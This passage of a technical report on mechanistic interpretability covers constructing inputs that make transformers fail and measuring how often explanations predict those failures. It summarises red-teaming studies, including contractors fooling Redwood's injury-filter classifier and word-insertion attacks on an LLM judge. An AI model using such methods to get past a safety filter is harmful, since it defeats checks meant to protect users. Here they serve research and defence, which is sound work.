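| LLaMa-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4,000 |

Setting the responsible neurons to zero greatly reduced the large values at the first token and at the repeated ones. This is good evidence that the same neurons produce the large values in both places.

The mechanism also predicts a failure without any repetition. In LLaMa-2, different first-layer heads handle different groups of tokens. If the first two tokens belong to the same group, that group's head should have trouble telling them apart. The two-token input "Sch Com" confirmed this. After the second layer's MLP, the vector at "Com" had a length of 16.5, close to the 18.4 at "Sch" and far above the usual length for a token that isn't first. This input was built by hand to test a prediction, but the prediction concerned an internal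 value rather than a wrong answer. Yona and colleagues don't report how often such inputs change the model's output.

The proposed fix changes a single neuron. The neuron's value is normal at the second token of an ordinary text, because that token is neither first nor part of a long repetition. The patch copies this value to every later token, which prevents new sinks from forming during generation. The first token keeps its sink. In the reported examples, the patch reduces or prevents the drift.

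The side effects were small. On five standard benchmarks, LLaMa-2's score changes ranged from −0.18 to +0.97 points. LLaMa-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and otherwise barely changed. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The paper calls these changes negligible, which seems fair for the LLaMa models but a slight understatement for Mistral.

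The fix leaves the first layer unchanged and only blocks the effects of its error. The explanation is also incomplete, because repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" in LLaMa-2 didn't create false sinks, and the researchers found this first-layer behaviour only in that model. Anyone trying to predict failures in Mistral would have to map its first layer separately.

### Many reliable and unreliable heads

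In a larger model, the main obstacle is often how many components influence a single answer. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to finish short lines of Python by closing one to four nested brackets. Each of the four answers is a single token, so the task is a four-way classification. All seven models were perfect with one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

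The researchers tested each head separately by checking which of the four tokens its output raised most. Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate on just one of the four versions of the task, six on two of them, and only one on all four. This head, head 0 in layer 30, was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%. The full model can be less accurate than this head because its output is a sum, in which less reliable components can outweigh the head's contribution.

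In the letter model, crowding head 1.0 can be enough to cause an error because no other head boosts c. In CodeLlama, an input could disable the best head without causing an error, or cause an error while that head still boosted the correct token. Predicting whether an input will cause an error therefore requires accounting for the balance between many components, which takes far more measurement than reading one table.

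Some of the interference has a simple structural cause. One MLP neuron in CodeLlama lowers the token for one bracket and raises the tokens for three and four. These effects reverse when its activation changes sign, so it can support either the one-bracket or the four-bracket token. But it can't raise the four-bracket token without also raising the three-bracket one. Similarly, the head that confuses "keep in mind" with "keep at bay" can't raise one answer without raising the other.

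Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by a factor of 1.1 to 2. This raised some models' accuracy on the bracket task from 0% to around 100%. The result fits their view that the right mechanism was present but outweighed. However, it is weaker evidence than it may look, because amplifying any component that already favours the right answer tends to help, whatever caused the error.

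Their bracket prompts came from templates, and the analysis came afterward. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) comes closer to building inputs from an explanation of how the model works. It studies how language models retrieve facts from a list such as "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Tim loves soup" and proposes three mechanisms. To answer who loves jam, a model could look up the second pair in the list, look up the pair that contains "jam", or follow a direct pointer to "Bob". All three give the same answer on ordinary text, so measuring accuracy can't distinguish them.

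The researchers therefore designed pairs of texts for a patching experiment. When they copy the relevant internal values from one text into the other, each mechanism predicts a different name. With three candidate names, the model's answer shows which mechanism determined it. A prompt with only two names couldn't show this. However, the name predicted by the pointer mechanism is also the correct answer to the text that supplied the values, so the patch may simply have copied over a finished answer.

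They also found that the positional signal spreads over neighbouring pairs when the target is in the middle of the list, while the other two signals stay sharp. A natural next test would be a long list with a question about a middle pair, written so that the other two signals are weak or point elsewhere. The predicted error would be a name from a neighbouring pair.

*Adversarial Lens* (2025) takes the words that a model's intermediate attention layers predict and uses them to produce plausible but adversarial inputs for evaluation tasks. Although this approach uses the model's internals, it isn't an example of the method this report covers. It needs no account of what any attention head does, so a successful input doesn't test one.

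### Tokens and disputable answers

Language models divide text into tokens less predictably than letter models do. "Berkeley" is a single token when a space precedes it, but otherwise splits into "Ber" and "keley". A prompt that repeats a word may therefore contain no repeated token for a duplicate-token head to match. Head 10.7 can partly handle this mismatch. In one example from *Copy Suppression*, it attended to "keley" and suppressed the single-token form of "Berkeley".

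Researchers usually avoid the problem by choosing single-token words. *Interpretability in the Wild* used only names, places and objects that are one token long, so that tokens fall at the same positions in every prompt from a template. The acronym study did much the same with its nouns. This makes patching straightforward but leaves open whether the results extend to longer names. In the bracket task, the tokenizer also affects which answer counts as right. A model that writes two closing brackets and then two more has produced correct Python, but its first token is marked wrong because it departs from the tokenizer's grouping. Rai and colleagues observe that models which depart from this grouping rarely finish correctly anyway, so the strict label does little harm here.

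The correct answer can be open to dispute. After "John gave a drink to", a speaker could continue with "the" or "his" as easily as with "Mary". Comparing only two names avoids this problem, but it ignores what the model would write. The repetition task has a similar weakness, because after a thousand copies of a word it's not obvious that the best next token is another copy.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, show how much the scoring can matter. They tested GPT-2 Small on 300 name prompts and counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model wrote was the right name. Accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 99.3% for the two-name comparison on similar sentences. Most of the failures occurred when the object that changed hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven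 objects. People hand keys to all sorts of recipients, so the model may have continued with a word that wasn't a name, which would count as a failure even if it still preferred "Mary" to "John".

Tests did not support the researchers' first explanation, that the wrong sense of "keys" was interfering with the name circuit. They had used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vectors into a large set of more specific features, and found one feature that was 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys. If this feature had caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four repetitions with freshly sampled prompts, "the keys" still caused failures at least 75% of the time, but a different feature ranked first each time.

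An author who started from that feature could have written dozens of new prompts about keys and correctly predicted that nearly all would fail, but been wrong about why they failed.

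## Measuring how common the failure is and whether the explanation predicts it

An error on "acaaaaaabe" shows only that the letter model fails on that one string, even if patching has confirmed the cause. The model might fail on thousands of similar strings or on no others. To find out, the author has to define a family of strings before running any of them, then count the errors.

### Three failure rates

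The string fits the template XYXXXXXXZW, where X is the repeated letter, Y the correct answer, Z the predicted wrong answer and W the last letter. Four different letters can fill the template in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways. McDougall's division of the alphabet among the second-layer heads sorts these strings into groups:

| Group | Condition | Strings | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed family | X and Y share a head, and Z belongs to another | 1,120 | Z |
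| Matched controls | Neither X nor Z shares a head with Y | 2,464 | Y |
| Set aside | Y and Z share a head | 1,456 | No clear test |

When Y and Z share a head, crowding should weaken both letters or neither, so those strings provide little evidence for or against the explanation. The sorting is coarse, and the QK and OV tables give a more exact prediction for each string.

The failure rate on the constructed family is the share of its 1,120 strings that the model gets wrong. The author should also report how often the wrong answer is Z. The failure rate on the controls shows how often similarly unusual strings fail for other reasons. The failure rate on the training distribution, about 1% for this model, shows how often ordinary strings fail.

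Suppose the rates were 70%, 3% and 1%. The gap between 70% and 3% would be strong evidence that sharing a head matters. The failure would still matter little in ordinary use, because only about one random ten-letter string in nine million belongs to the family. A test on a million random strings would have only an 11% chance of including a member of the family.

Larger families can hide behind a high accuracy too. In this invented test of a million strings, the model is 99% accurate:

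| | Strings | Errors | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| All other strings | 995,000 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

In general, if a family makes up a share $\pi$ of the inputs and the overall error rate is $\varepsilon$, the family's failure rate $r$ can be as high as

$$r\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\pi}$$

So a model with 99% accuracy can fail on every member of any family that makes up less than 1% of its inputs.

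The measured failure rate also depends on whether errors are counted per position or per string. At 99% accuracy per position, the letter model would get only about 90% of ten-letter strings entirely right if errors at the ten positions were independent.

### Running every possible string

With a small vocabulary, it is possible to test every string instead of a sample. Ten letters and a length of eight give $10^8$, or 100 million, strings. Because the model produces an output at every position, running it on all of them also covers every shorter string.

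The running time grows tenfold with each extra letter. At an assumed speed of a million strings per second, length 8 takes 100 seconds, length 10 just under three hours, length 12 about 12 days and length 15 about 32 years. For longer strings, it takes less time to enumerate patterns of repetition. A string of eight letters has only 4,140 possible patterns, and a string of ten has 115,975. The author can run every pattern with a few random choices of letters, then run every choice of letters for the patterns that fail most.

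Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested 151 small transformers on every possible input. These models work like the earlier largest-integer model, but every list has four integers from 0 to 63, which gives $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The models got 99.92% of them right on average.

In these models, lists made up entirely of numbers from 0 to 6 are also a natural family to test, because the head copies reliably only for numbers above about 6. For smaller numbers, the OV table may raise a different number's logit more than the number's own. There are only $7^4$, or 2,401, such lists, so a model could get all of them wrong and still be 99.98% accurate.

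Enumeration also shows how many failures an explanation misses. Suppose the letter model fails on 1 million of the 100 million eight-letter strings, and the explanation predicts 400,000 failures, of which 300,000 occur. Its predictions are right 75% of the time, far above the base rate of 1%, but they account for only 30% of the failures. An author who runs only hand-built strings can measure how often the predictions are right, but not what share of the failures they account for.

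### Sampling, searching and building by hand

When enumeration takes too much compute, random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If a model makes no errors on $n$ random inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still extends to about $3.7/n$, and all of those failures could fall in one family.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) found that deliberate attacks can be a far cheaper way to find failures than random sampling. Redwood Research trained a classifier to detect whether anyone was injured in the next sentence of a story, and used it to filter a language model's output. About 0.003% of the sentences that passed the first version of the filter still contained an injury, so finding one by random sampling would have meant labeling about 30,000 sentences, at a cost of around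 $10,000. Contractors with a tool that suggested word substitutions needed about 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8, to write a sentence that fooled the classifier. After Redwood trained the classifier on several thousand of these attacks, each new one took 26 minutes.

A later comparison found that the tool only doubled the contractors' speed on the mild examples they were mostly finding. Most of the thousandfold saving over random sampling therefore came from having people try to cause errors. However, the comparison with random sampling favors the contractors, because they could write sentences that the language model would almost never have produced. The contractors' times include failed attempts, because the researchers divided the total rewriting time by the number of successes.

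The tool accepted only sentences that fooled the classifier, so each classifier's failure rate on the attacks aimed at it was 100% by definition. A family of letter strings assembled from known failures would also have a 100% failure rate by definition. The informative figures came from running each classifier on attacks aimed at the others. In those tests, classifiers with more adversarial training missed fewer injuries.

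Programs can also generate attacks. *Adversarial Lens*, from December 2025, tested its attention-layer method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that judged the quality of arguments. Each attack put one word predicted by an intermediate layer into an argument. In some versions, the model then rewrote the argument from that word onward.

On 75 test examples, accuracy fell from 42% to 34% (about six test examples) when the judge had only a few examples in its prompt, and from 60% to 57% (about two test examples) when it had been trained on the task. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about six percentage points. Some choices of layer and position raised accuracy, and with rewriting the results ranged from 25% to 59%. A replacement word can also make an argument better or worse, so the original label may no longer be correct.

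Even a much larger effect would not show what causes the errors, because a search keeps any input that produces one, whether the cause is a crowded attention head, an odd token or a combination of small effects. To find the cause, a researcher has to form an explanation from some of the failures and use it to predict errors on new inputs and their controls.

| Method | Failures it tends to find | Main limitation |
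|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common ones | Misses rare families |
| Search by people or programs | Any that the search can reach | Gives no cause or overall failure rate |
| Construction from a mechanism | Those the explanation predicts | Misses those the explanation leaves out |

### A predicted failure in an addition model

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) predicted an error by analysis and then found it. Their model has one layer and three attention heads, and adds two five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it must work out the carries before it writes the digits that produce them.

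For each middle digit of the answer, the heads read three pairs of digits: the pair in the same column and the pairs in the next two columns to the right. An MLP layer then combines three facts:

1. the last digit of the sum in the same column;
2. whether the next column's sum is at least 10, exactly 9 or neither;
3. whether the sum in the column after that is at least 10.

The heads that calculate each digit read far enough to the right to handle a carry that passes through one column summing to 9, but not through two. In 445 + 555, the units sum to 10 and produce a carry, while the tens and hundreds both sum to 9 and pass it on. The correct thousands digit is 1, but the heads that calculate it read nothing to the right of the tens, so the explanation predicts that the model will write 0. The model did have high loss on questions like this, and low loss on questions such as 45 + 55, where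 the carry passes through only one column.

Quirke and Barez wrote 100 test questions by hand, including long carries such as 81818 + 18182, but they don't compare failure rates for long carries and matched controls. It is also unclear how much of the prediction came from studying the attention heads. They had already added long carries to the training data because these are rare, and the loss curves for carry questions were noisy. Someone who knew only that the model works from left to right might have suspected the same weakness.

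Their description can still be tested against a failure rate. In a random question, each column has a 10% chance of summing to 9 and a 45% chance of summing to at least 10. A model that fails exactly when a carry has to pass through two or more columns would get 1.35% of random five-digit questions wrong. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reproduced the one-layer model and counted 12,621 errors in a million questions, or 1.26%. If those questions were uniformly random, the predicted rate is close to the observed one.

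The same calculation casts doubt on the later paper's summary of the earlier model. Quirke and colleagues say the one-layer model uses only each column's last digit and whether the column produces a carry by itself. Such a model would fail whenever a carry had to pass through even one column, which happens in about 17% of random questions. The measured rate fits the 2023 description much better.

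The attempted fixes suggest that one layer is too few. Neither adding more long carries to the training data nor adding heads to the single layer reduced the final loss, though the extra carries sped up training. A model with two layers of three heads each made no errors in a million five-digit questions. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also found that one-layer models do not reach perfect accuracy on three-digit addition, though this alone doesn't show that long carries are the reason.

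This failure doesn't involve an overloaded head. The information about the carry never reaches the digit that needs it, so no duties collide.

Even a model that makes no errors on a million random questions may fail on the longest carries. In ten-digit addition, only about 3 in 10,000 random questions have the longest carries, so a test of a million would include about 300. A two-layer model made no errors on its million ten-digit questions, but zero errors in 300 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2% on the longest carries. Testing another 10,000 questions of that type would be more useful than testing another million random ones.

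### Predicting behaviour on unseen brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention patterns on ordinary inputs can predict what a model will do on a new kind of input. They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings, varying the number of layers and heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data.

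Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could reach perfect accuracy on them by checking the nesting or by counting. The unseen strings, such as "))((", had equal counts but bad nesting, so a model that counts accepts strings that a model that checks nesting would reject.

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but their results on the unseen ones varied widely. Sixty-six models accepted every unseen string, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, including three that rejected them all. Twelve one-layer models used only the first bracket, accepting strings that began with an open bracket and rejecting those that began with a closed one.

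To predict these differences, Li and colleagues looked at how heads attend from the end of an ordinary string. The depth at a position is the number of open brackets so far minus the number of closed ones, and a negative depth means the nesting has failed. Some heads separated the negative positions from the others by consistently giving one group more attention. Models with such a head were much more likely to reject the badly nested strings.

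The pattern also appeared among models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, wherever those models varied in their behaviour, so it was not just a difference between large and small models. No one-layer model had a depth-tracking head or learned to check nesting.

The heads were a less reliable explanation of how the models work. About 23% of those that tracked depth on ordinary strings no longer did so consistently on the unseen ones. The most common type attends to negative positions if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the other positions otherwise. On the unseen strings, which all end at depth zero, a quarter of these heads attended to the negative positions instead.

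Li and colleagues then replaced every head's attention weights with equal weights. Models with the most common type of depth-tracking head generally got better at rejecting badly nested strings. These heads therefore seem to correlate with the nesting rule without helping the model apply it, and may even interfere. But the test changed all the heads at once, so it can't show what any single head contributed.

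The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on the unseen ones. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Ablating a head on ordinary strings is therefore a poor way to tell whether it matters on an adversarial string.

These results are encouraging for predicting which general rule a model has learned, but much less so for using one head to predict its answer to one string. Anyone relying on the map for a string as unusual as "acaaaaaabe" should first measure head 1.0's attention on other strings with many repeats. Even then, the measurements may miss a relevant part of the model. The twelve models that relied on the first bracket showed almost no sign of it on ordinary strings, even though that rule would have misclassified half of the unbalanced ones.

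### Inputs where a circuit and its model disagree

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso) tests three circuits and shows how far an explanation can depart from its model. The first is GPT-2 Small's name circuit. The second, from the same model, completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, from a four-layer attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in a description of a Python function.

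For each task, they tested all million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts. In each pairing, they kept the circuit's values from the prompt and took all other values from the replacement prompt. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

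| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest | Mean with closely matched replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst case for the name circuit was the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model answered "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer was "them". The full model gave the right name in all ten worst cases, so the failures are in the explanation, not the model.

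Because "kiss" and "necklace" appear often among the worst cases, the paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active around romantic objects. The ten worst cases are weak evidence for this. They contain only six different prompts, three with a kiss or a necklace and three with a basketball, and five of the ten share one replacement prompt. The paper cites further evidence for the pattern, but a direct test would change only the object in a fixed set of sentences.

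The choice of replacement prompts has a large effect on the mean divergence, which fell from 5.15 to 0.59 when the replacements shared the original's place and object, as in the research that found the name circuit. Even then, the worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, so close matching doesn't remove the problem.

The year circuit's worst cases are easy to predict from its mechanism. They pair a prompt containing a late year, such as 1694, with a replacement containing an early one, such as 1601. The prompt allows only a few answers and the replacement allows nearly all of them, so any influence from outside the circuit spreads probability over wrong years. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

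The paper also calculates how many samples such an evaluation needs. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and 0.5 percentage points of slack takes 1,049 independent samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and 0.05 percentage points of slack takes 31,236. Neither bound covers the rarest inputs, which hand-built sequences usually target.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use proof instead of sampling to check whether a circuit matches its network. They join the two into one larger network, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a continuous region. They can also prove this for every value that the parts outside the circuit could take as the input varies over the region. In image models, circuits that they found by sampling stopped matching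 the full model after tiny changes to the input.

A letter can't be changed by a tiny amount, so a guarantee about nearby inputs has no direct use in the letter model. A guarantee about replacement values would be more useful because it would remove the dependence on replacement prompts seen in the table above. The method has not yet been shown to work for transformers that process text.

### Accuracy bounds from a mechanism

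Gross and colleagues use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs, rather than only checking that the explanation agrees with the model on samples. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof than running the model on every input, while keeping the bound close to the true accuracy.

In the four-number models, the head's output is a weighted average, so two different distractors together can't do more damage than the worse one alone. Checking lists made from 50, 7 and either 12 or 31 is therefore enough to certify the list 12, 31, 50, 7. Only lists with at most three different numbers need checking, and those the model gets right certify many others.

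A shorter proof uses more of the mechanism. In these models, a number's attention score depends almost entirely on its size and rises by 1.236 from one number to the next. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The proof can then group all numbers well below the largest and use worst-case values for their OV entries.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
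|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 70.2% | 2 million |

Computing the 95.31% bound takes about four million times less computation than running every list. The proof can't certify the other 4.69%, about 790,000 lists, but the models don't necessarily fail on them. These lists must include every real failure, of which there are about 13,400 on average. Running only the uncertified lists would give the exact accuracy with about 5% of the model runs, and would also show an attacker where to look.

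In a one-layer model like this one, repeating a single strong competitor is at least as damaging as mixing it with weaker ones. This result, from the argument about distractors, also supports a choice made earlier for the letter model. The proof doesn't apply to the letter model, which has two layers, but the principle is a reasonable starting point.

Researchers can also use the bounds to grade an explanation. The shorter proofs treat the table of attention scores as if it varied only with the size of the number. Models whose tables fit this description better tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy, measured by the tightness of the bound, and its simplicity, measured by the length of the proof. Improving one usually makes the other worse.

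The main obstacle is noise that the explanation doesn't cover. If a researcher simplifies each of the head's matrices separately, the errors are small, but the researcher then has to assume in the proof that they combine in the worst possible way. In the four-number models, this assumption made the bound useless, even though the actual errors mostly cancelled. Larger models have more layers in which errors can build up, and Gross and colleagues did not attempt models with MLP layers or layer normalization.

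### Choosing strings that suit the theory

The person who writes the strings may also want the theory to succeed. If they try 20 strings, each with a 1% chance of failing for a reason unrelated to the theory, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure. If strings this unusual fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, that chance rises to 88%. Reporting only the failure would make the theory look much better supported than it is.

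The method already requires the author to name each wrong answer in advance. For a whole family of sequences, the author should also record in advance, in a dated file, the template, the controls, the expected failure rates and what result would count against the explanation. For the letter template, the author could commit to abandoning the shared-head account if the family's failure rate is less than ten times that of the controls.

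Running all 5,040 strings means the author no longer chooses the letters, but the author still chooses the template. The author should therefore report every template tried, including those on which the model did well. If five templates should have caused errors and only one did, the explanation has failed four tests. Quirke and colleagues say they discarded earlier accounts of the addition models that failed their controls. A record of those accounts and the tests that ruled them out would help readers judge the account they kept.

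Strings written by someone else test the explanation harder than the author's own. The author gives a colleague the written explanation but none of the model's outputs, and the colleague writes 50 strings that the model should get wrong and 50 that it should get right. If the colleague can't tell which strings the model should get wrong, the explanation depends on judgments that the author never wrote down. The colleague can also look for strings that the model should get right according to the explanation, but where some other part of the model might interfere. An author who believes the explanation is unlikely to think of these.

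For prompts in ordinary language, deciding the correct answer may require judgment, so whoever labels the prompts should not know which ones are expected to fail. Similarly, a Redwood researcher rated the severity of the injuries in its attack sentences without knowing which classifier each sentence had targeted.

The explanation should also predict failures better than simpler rules that require no knowledge of the heads. One such rule is that any string with seven copies of a letter fails. This rule predicts errors on all 2,464 controls, whereas the shared-head account predicts none. If the model fails on 70% of the family and 65% of the controls, the analysis of the heads has added very little to the simple rule.
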